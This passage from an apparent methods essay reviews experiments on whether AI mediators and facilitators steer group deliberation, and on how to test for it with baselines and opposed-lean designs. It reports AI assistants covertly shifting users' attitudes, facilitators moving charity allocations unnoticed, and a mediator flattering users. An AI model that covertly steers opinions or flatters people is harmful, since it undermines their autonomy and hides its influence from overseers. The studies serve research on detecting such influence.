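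*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. Another could accept suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information cannot fully explain the shift. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too, but because they chose to ignore the suggestions, they may have differed from the others to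 begin with.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. This time the researchers recorded everyone's attitudes weeks in advance. People who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, and the control group did not.

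Most participants described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Any one of them could have been right about not being influenced, since the half-point shift in the first experiment is an average. But if half of the participants had been unaffected, the other half would have had to shift by nearly a full point on average. The researchers expected a warning to help, as warnings have against misinformation. Some people were told about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

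Participants can be steered even if they accept only points they agree with. *Reactive Writers* (2026), which examined how people write with an opinionated assistant, found that participants took up only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they got to judge. The study was not designed to establish cause and effect, but a hypothetical example shows how this selection could matter. Suppose there are five good arguments on each side of a question, and a reader would accept two from each. If a mediator passes on only the five in favour, the reader accepts two in favour and none against. The reader sincerely agrees with both and would give an interviewer a good reason for accepting either.

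We can't estimate an ordinary mediator's influence from these experiments, because the researchers built the lean in deliberately and participants wrote alone. The finding that participants didn't notice the lean applies more readily to mediators. If people call a deliberately one-sided assistant balanced, they are unlikely to detect a mediator's slight, unintended lean.

### A facilitator that people preferred

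Parisi and colleagues measured consensus, direction and satisfaction together in two experiments on live groups, with real money at stake. In total, 846 people filled 879 places in groups of three, a few of them taking part twice, and the researchers gave away $7,200. Each group went through three rounds, with a different kind of facilitation in each, in random order. In every round, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the split in a text chat for up to five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more had more say over where the money went.

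Study 1 had 204 participants and compared three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same short instruction to help the group reach an exact split. Study 2 had 675 participants and used only Gemini. In one round, the facilitator summarised the discussion. In another, it checked the discussion against a list of common problems, such as a member who has gone quiet or an agreement nobody has justified, and intervened when it detected one. The remaining round had no facilitator. The instructions for both strategies forbade the model from introducing its own ideas.

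Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. Parisi and colleagues measured consensus with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement among people with what chance would produce, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In Study 2 the average score rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter, each with a standard error of about 2. An improvement would have been hard to detect, because the typical group without a facilitator finished at the maximum of 100.

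The facilitators changed how the money was divided, but anyone looking only at the consensus scores would have missed this. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser.

Parisi and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to the facilitators' habit of restating outlying proposals. A chat they reproduce from Study 1 shows how this can happen. Two of the charities protected animals and one housed orphans. One member had put 20% towards the orphans. Another had given them nothing, but said they could "definitely change". The Gemini facilitator mentioned the possibility of a 50/50/0 split, then proposed it, asked the remaining members to confirm it and announced it as the group's decision. It stated the split in five consecutive messages in under 90 seconds. It also asked twice whether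 anyone wanted to make a case for the orphans, and nobody did. The members were delighted. One wrote "Well that was easy lol", and another was "proud of us".

In another chat, the facilitator, GPT-5 mini, opened by offering three ready-made splits, one of them labelled "urgent need", and the first person to answer picked that one. The minimal instructions in Study 1 did not rule out offering such options.

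Repetition is a plausible mechanism, but it does not fully explain the result. Outlying proposals can be high or low, so repeating them should push some groups up and others down. A consistent fall for one charity needs a further explanation, such as the outliers being mostly low or the facilitator repeating low ones more often. The fall was also larger with the facilitator that mainly asked questions, whereas Parisi and colleagues associate repetition particularly with the summariser. They describe the analysis as exploratory because they chose the sample size to detect changes in consensus and could compare nine charities under two strategies.

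They call the shift "algorithmic steering", a broader use of the word than S. They compared a facilitator with no facilitator, so facilitation itself might have caused the shift, and a human who summarised the chat might have had the same effect. The two strategies differed by only 1.7 points on the Global Fund for Women. The study shows that a group's decision can shift while its agreement score stays the same, but it doesn't show that Gemini leans against women's charities.

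When asked at the end which round they preferred, participants chose a facilitated one significantly more often than expected by chance. Those who preferred the summariser mentioned structure and recaps most often (141 times), then inclusivity (90), with comments such as "made sure everyone was heard". Those who preferred the problem-spotter mentioned its questions 134 times and inclusivity 106 times. Inclusivity comes first when the two groups are pooled, which is presumably why Parisi and colleagues call it the primary reason.

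Participation was no more equal, however. The variance in how many messages the three members sent was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the problem-spotter, differences well within the margin of error. People sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 per round instead of 15. Inclusion could also mean having others acknowledge your point, which message counts don't measure. But participants also rated how heard they felt after each round, and those ratings were no higher with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5) than without one (4.5). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

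The satisfaction ratings are just as unhelpful. Average satisfaction with the outcome was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, so it gave no hint that one charity had lost money in two of them. In Study 1, participants preferred Gemini and GPT to Haiku, although Gemini and GPT each wrote more than 500 words per chat while the three humans together wrote about 100 to 120. With Haiku the humans talked more and liked it least. (Parisi and colleagues also state that people reported greater trust in the process where the facilitators had most influence, but the survey questions they list don't include one about trust.)

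### The Habermas Machine's participants and outside raters

Tessler and colleagues asked participants after each question whether their view had changed. Participants said it had moved "closer to the group opinion" in 30.1% of rounds, had not changed in 60.3%, and had moved in some other way in 4.6%.

The 30.1% may not be the share of people whom deliberation persuaded. Some of them may have meant only that they agreed with the group, as in the Alabama poll. They had already rated how strongly they endorsed each statement, though, which should have reduced the urge to express agreement again. Some of the 60.3% may have changed their views and forgotten where they started. Even when a person correctly reports moving closer to the group, the report doesn't show whether a fair statement or a slanted one persuaded them.

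Another answer from the same survey is harder to reconcile with the 60.3%. In 66.6% of rounds, participants chose the final group statement over the opinion they had written themselves as the best expression of their current view. The two percentages add up to 126.9%, so if they cover the same rounds, participants in at least 26.9% of rounds reported both that their view had not changed and that a machine-written text now expressed it better than their own words did.

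Participants could give the same two answers whether the machine had put their views well or their views had shifted without their noticing, so the survey can't be used to tell these cases apart. The first case is plausible because participants had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average, while the machine wrote longer and more polished text. People often feel that someone else has put their view better than they could.

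Tessler and colleagues also found that the more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their final ratings reflected the other members' initial ones. They suggest that a good statement of common ground allowed people to shift. That may be right, but participants chose how strongly to endorse the statement, so the influence could run the other way, since someone who has already moved towards the group will tend to like a text that expresses the group's position.

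Outside raters avoid some of these problems because they have no opinion change to explain. Tessler and colleagues had 155 people from outside the groups compare the machine's statements with ones by human mediators. The raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, and less likely to represent the writer's own opinion. This last finding seems to be why the paper's abstract calls them more "unbiased".

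The raters' judgement that the machine's statements sounded less personal than the human mediators' is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems. The human mediators were ordinary participants, assigned the role at random, given some training and promised a bonus, so the machine was compared only with amateurs. An impersonal statement can also be slanted. For example, "The group recognised the contribution that young workers make" doesn't express an author's opinion, but it favours votes at 16 if only one member mentioned young workers. The raters saw no significant difference between machine and human statements on whether they fairly summarised the opinions, which was the question closest to slant, or on whether they included the minority view.

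Raters also judge one statement at a time, so they could miss a small, consistent lean. Each statement could be a reasonable summary of its group's views even if the lean shifts the average across hundreds of groups.

### When a model is trained on approval

Another reason to be careful with favourable ratings of the Habermas Machine is that its makers trained it to get them. Both of its models learned from earlier participants' ratings or rankings. High endorsement shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence of qualities that participants could not see when rating a statement, such as whether it left out somebody else's argument.

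Suppose, as a simplification, that the machine picks the draft with the highest predicted approval out of sixteen, and that approval scores follow a bell curve. The winner will on average score about 1.77 standard deviations above the typical draft. If slant is unrelated to approval, the winner will on average be as slanted as a typical draft, so ratings will rise without any gain in fairness. If slant and approval have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because one-sided prose reads more confidently, the winner's slant will on average be about 0.53 standard deviations (0.3 × 1.77) further in the direction associated with higher approval, even if no one intended it.

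Approval does reveal some slant. Opponents of votes at 16 would give a low rank to a statement that openly favoured the change, and the ranked-choice vote gives their rankings equal weight. This check works best when a group is evenly divided and the slant is easy to see, but it works badly when four out of five members already lean the same way or when the slant comes from leaving something out.

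In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had an LLM write its own rules for facilitating discussions. The rules were based on 432 conversations, including participants' feedback, and were revised using judgments from another LLM, which the researchers had calibrated to agree with human annotators. In 462 live conversations with the new facilitator, participants reported feeling safer and better heard, with less friction, than participants in the earlier conversations had. The facilitator also wrote 29% fewer words. The discussions probably did feel better. But the outcome measures were whether groups agreed, whether they reached a valid deal and how much they wrote, and a facilitator that nudged every group towards the same charity could have scored well on all three.

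Parisi and colleagues point out that when developers select models by human preference, they reward group facilitators that feel effective even if the outcome is no better. As training on approval improves, approval becomes less useful for detecting problems, because people will like even the models that still have them.

### What reports are still good for

Participants' reports still matter, because whether people accept a process as legitimate depends partly on what they think of it, and only they can report that. If the members of a citizens' assembly feel that a machine attributed views to them that they never expressed, a proof that S was zero won't make them accept the result. Their objection is a finding even if they are wrong about the cause.

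Reports can also show whether people understood what they agreed to. A researcher can ask participants to restate the group statement in their own words, or to give the best argument against it. If most of a group endorses a statement but few can say what it commits them to, the group's convergence deserves less weight. These questions test participants' knowledge, so they don't depend on participants' insight into why they changed their minds.

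Asking participants whether they felt pressure is also useful, though a report of pressure is stronger evidence than a report of none. Participants who say they kept quiet because the group seemed to have decided are describing something they were aware of, and there is usually little reason to doubt them. Participants who report no pressure may not have noticed any. Complaints should be taken seriously too. In Parisi and colleagues' Study 2, 71 comments asked the summariser to interrupt less, and one person complained that "it just wanted me to repeat and clarify what I already said". This feedback is useful to a designer whether or not the interruptions changed any allocations.

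The accuracy of participants' reports also depends on when they are made. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task, but are less reliable when they have to explain themselves afterwards. A few participants could think aloud as they read a group statement, which would show whether they noticed the argument about working teenagers. Talking might make them read more carefully than usual, so it would be sensible to use separate groups for this and leave those groups out of the main comparison.

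Reports are most informative when researchers assign mediators at random and compare the reports across them. If more people feel pressured with mediator A than with mediator B, the difference can be attributed to the mediators, even if each person's account of the pressure is muddled. If A and B get the same fairness ratings but their groups finish two points apart, this shows directly that participants could not tell that the mediators had influenced them differently.

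## Comparing with no mediator and with a human mediator

Besides reading a model's text, people in an AI-mediated session answer the same question twice, spend time thinking about it and learn what a few strangers believe. Any of these could change a rating. A baseline keeps some of these activities but has no AI mediator. Subtracting the baseline's result from the AI groups' result removes the effects of the activities they share.

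| Baseline | What participants do | What the subtraction removes |
|---|---|---|
| Survey only | Rate the proposition twice | Chance movement, the effect of answering twice, news between the surveys |
| Private reflection | Read the same information and think or write about it alone | Information and private thought |
| Reading opinions | Read what the other members wrote | Learning where others stand and why |
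| Unmoderated talk | Discuss the question directly | Argument and social pressure among members |
| Human mediation | Follow the same procedure, with a person writing the statements | The mediation procedure |

A study that compares AI mediation only with a survey can't show whether a leaflet would have done as well. Only the last baseline comes close to measuring steering (S), because S is defined by comparing two mediators. If groups with an AI move a point further than groups with no mediator, the AI may favor one side, or any competent mediator might have moved them just as far.

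### Answering the survey twice

In the deliberative polls run with Meta, ratings moved even among people who only filled in the questionnaires. A survey-only group also shows the effect of outside events. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes a deliberative poll on climate and energy in which 962 Americans talked in 104 small online groups. Software ran the discussions, giving each speaker 45 seconds, prompting people who were not taking part and checking whether the group thought it had covered a proposal well enough to move on. Another 661 people only answered the questionnaire, in early August and again in late September 2021. If a heatwave in between had made everybody more worried about the climate, both groups' answers would have shown it.

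The deliberators' views changed significantly on 66 of the 72 propositions. But they had also read briefing materials and listened to panels, so comparing them with the survey-only sample can't show how much the software contributed. A slanted briefing would produce the same gap as a slanted moderator. The researchers also drew two separate samples from one panel and weighted them to match, instead of randomly splitting a single pool of willing participants. People who agree to spend hours deliberating may differ from people who agree to fill in a form in ways that the weighting doesn't correct.

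### Thinking it over alone

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls the private weighing of reasons "deliberation within" and argues that talking is useful mainly because it prompts this. If he is right, a group might change its views because each member thought about the issue, and the mediator might have contributed little to the change.

*Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2017 experiment that randomly assigned 402 constituents of two US senators to one of three ways of considering immigration reform. Some joined a moderated online text chat for 45 minutes to an hour. Others worked alone through a survey that copied the chat step by step, with the same background information and videos, and with minimum times before they could move on. The rest had access to all of this material but could skip it.

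The researchers combined 41 survey questions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100. People who deliberated alone scored 3.3 points higher than those who could skip the material, and people who joined a chat scored 5.8 points higher. So people who never spoke to anyone showed more than half the benefit measured in those who joined a chat.

These questions covered satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and trust. They did not compare policy ratings before and after, so we can't tell from the experiment how far private thought moves opinions. People in the chats reported changing their minds more than people working alone did (9 points above the comparison group, against 5), but such reports are unreliable for the reasons given earlier. People working alone gained more on a factual quiz (7 points against 4), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

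The design also had an attendance problem. People could complete the private version whenever it suited them, in 10 to 20 minutes. The chat required them to turn up at a fixed time, and 32 of those who did never completed the survey afterwards. The people in each condition therefore differed somewhat. Minozzi and colleagues reweighted the data so that the groups matched on age, party, education and other measured characteristics. This was sensible, but it doesn't adjust for characteristics they didn't measure.

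A private version of the Habermas Machine procedure would be easy to set up. Participants would write an opinion, criticise it as an opponent might, revise it and rate the proposition again, over the same length of time as a mediated session. This would directly test whether writing and self-criticism soften people's views without a group statement.

Different baselines without a mediator may give different results. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who reflected in writing for seven minutes ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than people who watched an unrelated video. The same mediated groups would therefore appear more moderate when compared with the writers than with the video watchers. Researchers should choose the baseline in advance or report both comparisons.

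### Reading what the others wrote

The Habermas Machine's main experiments had 1,692 participants in 349 groups, spread across three cohorts. Tessler and colleagues found that group agreement (G, the gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing) rose by 8.6 points in one cohort (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 12), 9.3 in another (6 to 12) and 5.9 in the third (2 to 10). All three intervals are above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise.

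These people learned from the machine's statements what the rest of their group thought, and that alone might have brought their views closer together. The researchers therefore recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their G fell by half a point, with an interval from about −3 to +2. Tessler and colleagues also tested the difference between the two kinds of session and found it significant. They were right to, because a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in another don't establish that the conditions differ.

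This is the best evidence that the Habermas Machine does more than pass opinions around, but it has some weaknesses. The 372 opinion readers were an additional cohort, so participants were not randomly assigned to read opinions or statements. The main cohorts also wrote a critique and then rated and ranked a fresh set of statements, while the opinion readers had no critique phase. The gap of about eight points therefore reflects the difference between the whole procedures, and some of it may come from the main cohorts spending longer on the question.

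The flat result also depends on the measure, because the opinion readers could have moved closer together without anyone crossing neutral. That would lower the variance (V) but leave G unchanged. Reporting V for both kinds of session would show whether this happened.

Tessler and colleagues did check one effect of the extra work. In the main cohorts, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time, but that might only be because they had worked on it. To test this, another experiment had 245 people in 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. They preferred the statements that used the critiques. Effort can't explain that preference, because everyone had made the same effort.

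A study of opinion change could use this method. The mediator would use the critiques from some groups and ignore those from others, and comparing the groups' final position ratings would show whether using the critiques made a difference. In the existing experiment, each participant judged both kinds of statement, so the results show only which text people liked.

### Talking without a mediator

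For a live facilitator, the natural baseline is the same chat without the facilitator, which Parisi and colleagues used in their charity experiments. This baseline suits caucus mediation less well because members of a Habermas Machine group never meet. Letting them talk to each other removes the mediator but also adds tone, speed, interruptions and the chance to answer back. If the talking group converges less, any of these changes might be the reason.

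The effect of unmoderated discussion also differs between groups with and without initial disagreement. All 391 three-person groups in Li and colleagues' experiment held a ten-minute text discussion without AI, whatever they had done beforehand. The researchers measured how extreme each person's view was by its distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the 88 groups with no opposing views at the start, the average rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the discussion. In the 303 groups with disagreement, it went from 1.92 to 1.96, a change that could easily be due to chance.

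People who already agree tend to move one another toward more extreme views through discussion, and people who disagree apparently don't. If the AI condition happened to contain more mixed groups than the baseline, the AI would seem to moderate people's views when the effect really came from the makeup of the groups. Researchers should form all the groups by the same rule, then randomly assign which ones get a mediator.

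### Equal movement can hide a push

A good baseline can still lead to a weak inference. For example, Li and colleagues concluded that their reflection chatbot does not systematically steer people because ratings moved by a similar average amount whether people had used the chatbot or watched the video.

Suppose 100 people watch the video, and 40 move up a point, 40 move down a point and 20 stay where they are. The average size of the change is 0.8 points, and the average opinion hasn't moved. Now suppose that with a chatbot, 15 of the people who moved down would move up instead, so 55 go up and 25 go down. The average size of the change is still 0.8, but average opinion has risen by 0.3 points. That rise wouldn't show up in a comparison of sizes, even though it is almost as large as the drift against facial recognition that Li and colleagues found across their whole sample.

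The direction of the changes, which did not differ between conditions, is more reassuring, but the experiment could not have detected a small push. It covered three topics, which leaves about 130 people per topic in each condition. If individual changes have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two conditions on one topic has a standard error of

√(1/130 + 1/130) ≈ 0.12

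and a 95% interval that extends about a quarter of a point either way. The true interval is probably wider, since people in the same group influence each other. A push of a quarter of a point could therefore go unnoticed. Supporting a claim of no steering would take an equivalence test, in which the researchers state beforehand how small a difference they would count as negligible and then show that the whole interval falls inside that margin.

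Ratings moved by 0.42 points among chatbot users and 0.24 among video watchers before the discussion, then by 0.55 and 0.70 during it. Li and colleagues think the chatbot brought forward some of the reconsideration that the discussion would have prompted anyway, but the discussion might also have hidden steering by the chatbot. The average change up to the start of the discussion, counting falls as negative, is the cleaner measure of steering because participants have not yet heard from two other people who used the same chatbot.

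They are more cautious in their ethics statement, where they acknowledge that even a carefully designed neutral AI could steer opinion unintentionally. Their chatbot also had an easier task than a mediator does, because it talked to one person at a time, was told not to advocate anything, and never had to write down what a group thinks.

### The Habermas Machine against human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group served as its mediator and could earn roughly 50% more by writing statements that the group liked best. On each question, the other five members saw one statement from the machine and one from their human mediator.

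Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated their quality higher. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected ratings, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for it.

In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues summarise these findings as AI mediation "outperforming human mediation". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that people somewhat preferred the machine's texts to those of lay people with some training and a financial incentive. The lay people's texts were still preferred 44% of the time. Professional mediators might do better, though writing a short statement from five written opinions isn't really what they practise.

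The preference also doesn't show which mediator changed people's positions. A group might prefer the machine's wording even though the human's argument changed its members' minds. Every group read both statements on every question, so its final ratings reflect both. Estimating S, as defined earlier, requires some groups with only mediator A and others with only mediator B, and this experiment had neither.

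Participants' beliefs about authorship could also matter. According to the article's general description of the procedure, participants knew that an algorithm had generated the group statements. The main article doesn't say whether members of the human-mediator groups knew which of the two statements a person had written. If they did, the 56% partly measures how they feel about algorithms.

Tessler and colleagues did look at whether human mediation brings people together, in an exploratory analysis of the rounds that the human won. They found convergence similar to the machine's, and suggest that it may come from caucus mediation as such. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer posted on an online forum, reports more simply that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did. (The explainer also calls them untrained, which the article contradicts.)

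The simpler version leaves out a serious problem. Whether the human wins a round is itself a result of the experiment, and it may depend on how easy the group was to bring together. Suppose neither mediator has any effect. Half of the rounds are easy, and G rises by 16 points in them whatever anyone writes. The other half are hard, and G doesn't change, so the average rise is 8 points. Suppose also that human mediators win 60% of the easy rounds and 28% of the hard ones, or 44% overall.

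Of the rounds the human won, 68% are easy, so G rises by an average of about 11 points. Of the rounds the machine won, 36% are easy, and the average rise is under 6 points. The human mediators would appear to produce nearly twice as much convergence as the machine, although by assumption neither produced any. With different winning rates, the error would favour the machine. It is still plausible that caucus mediation produces the convergence, but testing this requires groups that had a human mediator and no machine.

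The human mediators' groups had no critique phase either, so nobody has seen how human mediators perform under the full procedure. Every group in the virtual citizens' assembly used the machine, so the opinion shifts there have no baseline with a human mediator.

### Other comparisons with people

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) compared an AI with professional mediators in the private conversation that prepares someone for a negotiation. Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with flatmates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes preparing with a system built on GPT-4o, and eighteen with a human mediator.

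On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose by 0.67 with the AI and 0.64 with the human. Bergen and Kraus describe the two mediators as broadly comparable on such measures. This fairly describes the averages, but the sample is too small to show that the effects are equal. If individual changes have a standard deviation of one point, the confidence interval for the difference extends about two thirds of a point either way, which is as large as the rise in trust itself.

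They also report that only human mediators significantly improved students' confidence in negotiating. Students with a human mediator went from 2.91 to 3.82, and those with the AI went from 3.53 to 3.87. Because the two groups finished almost level, most of the apparent advantage comes from the human-mediated group's lower starting point, and some of it may be regression to the mean.

The AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Afterwards, students who had used the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 points), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI's users were becoming more entrenched. The sample is tiny, and the AI and the humans differed in many ways besides flattery, so the cause is uncertain.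 Still, similar trust ratings don't show that the two kinds of mediator had similar effects.

A second model in Bergen and Kraus's system checked every message before it went out and rejected only 2.6%. One friendly remark is harmless, and the checker had no rule about how many there should be. A slight slant could pass a similar check for the same reason. Affirmation later fell to 16.8% under new instructions with 22 other students, but Bergen and Kraus acknowledge that they did not compare the two versions directly.

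*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a much larger experiment that comes closer to what the field needs. The researchers randomly assigned 671 participants in a deliberative poll in Finland to meet face to face with human moderators, online with human moderators, or online with an automated moderator. Participants discussed drug policy and fuel prices, and all had the same briefing materials and could question experts. The abstract gives the design and hypotheses but no results.

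The useful comparison is between the two online conditions, because participants deliberate online in both but have a different kind of moderator. The software also differs, since the human moderators used Zoom and the automated one had its own platform. Participants also answered three surveys before the deliberation and one after it. If ratings drift across the first three, the researchers will see how much change to expect without any discussion.

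Lindell and colleagues predict that opinions will become more progressive on average, and by the same amount in all three conditions. If they had run only the automated condition, a progressive shift would have raised the suspicion that the software steered participants. If the same shift appears with human moderators, the software can't be its only cause, though the briefing materials might be. The prediction of no difference between conditions is harder to confirm. With around ten people per group, each condition has only about 22 groups, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence unless the confidence intervals are narrow.

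Automated moderators of this kind mostly manage turns and agendas, so they have fewer ways to slant a discussion than a model that writes the group's conclusions. Evidence that these moderators don't steer a group would not show that such a model doesn't. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* also reports that participants rated its automated platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. However, the projects had different topics and participants, and the ratings measure satisfaction rather than steering.

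### What a fair human baseline needs

Most importantly, each group must have only one mediator, human or AI, throughout. Researchers should assign the mediator at random, preferably once everybody is online. If people know beforehand that they are in the condition with a fixed appointment, some won't turn up, as happened to Minozzi and colleagues. If the human mediators are chosen from the participants, the AI groups should also lose one randomly chosen member so that group sizes match.

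Both kinds of mediator should work from the same written opinions and aim at the same goal. The Habermas Machine comparison did this reasonably well, since the bonus gave the human mediators a reason to write what the group would endorse, and the makers had trained the machine to do the same. Both mediators should also go through the critique round, so that the machine doesn't get a second attempt with feedback while the human gets only one attempt.

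Fixing the length of statements in advance, for example at 100 to 130 words for everyone, is better than adjusting for length later. The mediator determines how long a statement is, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can introduce bias.

Time is harder to match. Tessler and colleagues note that the machine wrote its statements within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. A group waiting for a human mediator therefore has more time to think. The simplest solution is to hold back the machine's statement until a human would have finished. This removes the machine's speed advantage from the comparison, but speed is easy to measure separately.

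The number of drafts also matters. The Habermas Machine picks the winner of a simulated election among sixteen drafts, and in their later paper Tessler and colleagues report that this election contributed most to high endorsement. The human mediators had no such election. Researchers could ask human mediators for several drafts and have the same ranking model choose between them, or have the machine submit a single unselected draft. They could also keep the difference and state that they are comparing a system with a person.

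Even with all of this in place, a gap between the human and AI groups may reflect the AI's skill rather than steering. S compares equally competent mediators, but a clearer writer may move people further towards a perfectly fair statement. If the AI groups end half a point higher, the human baseline can't show whether the cause is the AI's lean or its skill. It can show that the procedure alone does not account for the result.

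### Human mediators have leans too

Human mediators have their own biases. Someone who thinks that 16-year-olds should vote may unintentionally give slightly more attention to the argument about working teenagers. If a study uses one mediator for all its human groups, it compares the AI with that person's habits and opinions.

So the human condition needs several mediators, and the analysis has to allow for the differences between them. Suppose J mediators each serve n groups. Let σₘ be the standard deviation of the mediators' own effects on the final ratings, and σ_g the standard deviation of the results among groups that share a mediator. The variance of the human condition's average is then

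σₘ²/J + σ_g²/(J·n)

More groups shrink the second term, but only more mediators shrink the first. If σₘ is 0.3 points and σ_g is 0.8, a study with 60 human-mediated groups has these standard errors:

| Mediators | Groups each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.11 |

An analyst who treated the 60 groups as independent, ignoring the mediators, would report about 0.11 in every row. With two mediators, the true figure is more than twice that, and the analyst could easily mistake one person's lean for a difference between human and machine mediators.

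Using sixty mediators with one group each gives the most precise average, but it makes σₘ impossible to estimate, because the effect of an unusual mediator can't be distinguished from that of an unusual group. The Habermas Machine experiment had this structure, with 75 mediators for 75 groups. To separate mediator effects from group effects, each mediator has to serve at least two groups on the same question. Even 20 mediators with three groups each give only a rough estimate. With the numbers above, σₘ² is 0.09 and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.11. Describing how much human mediators vary will therefore require more groups per mediator.

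Researchers can also have the mediators rate every proposition before meeting their first group. If researchers then assign mediators to groups at random, they can check whether groups end up closer to their own mediator's view. Randomly assigning each mediator a stance is a stronger test, because mediators who already favour a proposition may differ from the others in other ways.

An estimate of σₘ lets us compare the AI's effect with the usual variation among human mediators. Suppose the AI groups finish 0.3 points above the human average and σₘ is also 0.3. If the mediators' effects follow a bell curve, about one human mediator in three is at least that far above or below the average. For a single group, then, using the AI is no riskier than using a human mediator picked at random.

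However, if 100 human mediators in a national programme each serve the same number of groups and their leans centre on zero, the leans largely cancel, and the average push across the programme will typically be about 0.03 points. A single model with a push of 0.3 points applies it to every group. But human leans may not centre on zero, since professional mediators often have similar educations and may share political views. If they do share a lean, hiring more of them would not remove it, and an AI that matched them perfectly would have it too.

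## Swapping mediators that lean in different directions

Comparing two AI mediators can help separate a mediator's lean from its skill, which a human baseline can't do. Researchers randomly assign groups to two mediators that are as alike as possible, except that one leans for the proposition and the other against it. If the groups' final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the mediators, and if the mediators differ only in lean, it is steering (S).

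### Human moderators with assigned opinions

The best precedent, Spada and Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), is older than language models. It studied 107 politics students at Yale who were voting on their own coursework. They could choose either three short papers or one short and one long paper, and either a single final exam on the whole course or a midterm and a narrower final. The votes were binding, and the students didn't know they were in an experiment.

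The students discussed each question for 15 minutes in 24 groups of four to six, then voted by secret ballot. Each group had a graduate student as moderator. Chance decided whether the moderator would favour one option, favour the other or stay neutral. Moderators with an assigned opinion read out three short statements in support of it, at the beginning, middle and end, and could nod or shake their heads while students spoke. They complained afterwards that the script had paralysed them and left them with little influence. The votes suggest otherwise:

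| | Moderator against | Neutral moderator | Moderator in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for the long paper | 1 of 34 (3%) | 7 of 41 (17%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| Votes for the midterm | 20 of 27 (74%) | 46 of 49 (94%) | 30 of 31 (97%) |

Changing the moderator's opinion from one side to the other moved the vote on papers by about 35 percentage points and the vote on exams by about 23. An earlier working paper, *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010), pooled the two votes and counted how many students abandoned their original preference. With a neutral moderator, 15 of 90 did, compared with 25 of 66 when the moderator pushed for a change and none of 58 when the moderator backed what the student already thought. So a moderator can also steer by preventing changes of mind that the discussion would otherwise have produced. A study that looked only for unusually large amounts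 of opinion change would miss this.

The published analysis treats the students' votes as independent. Spada and Vreeland justify this by saying that they formed the groups at random, but students in one group hear the same moderator and one another. The average group had 4.5 members, so a correlation of 0.2 between votes within a group would make the standard errors about √(1 + 3.5 × 0.2) ≈ 1.3 times as large. The effect of favouring the long paper, compared with staying neutral, would then fall from 2.5 standard errors to 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The gap between the two opposed moderators would fall from about 3.8 to 2.9, which is still hard to attribute to chance.

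Comparing moderators with opposing opinions is also fairer than comparing opinionated moderators with neutral ones. In the printed script for the first discussion, both kinds of opinionated moderator speak three times, but neutral moderators say nothing at the halfway point, so they differ from the others in how much they talk as well as in having no opinion.

Each statement combined an endorsement with an argument, such as that three papers require three separate ideas. Some students may have found the argument convincing. The experiment can't separate the argument's effect from the endorsement's, so S includes both.

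Spada and Vreeland contrast their method with an earlier study of a national deliberation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where local leaders were randomly assigned to discussion groups. The identity of the leader explained more than a third of the variation in outcomes. But the leaders differed in charm, knowledge and standing as well as in their opinions, and any of these could have influenced a group. At Yale, Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned the opinion itself. Researchers who swap AI mediators can likewise either use models that already differ or give one model different opinions.

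### Measuring lean on the questions the groups will discuss

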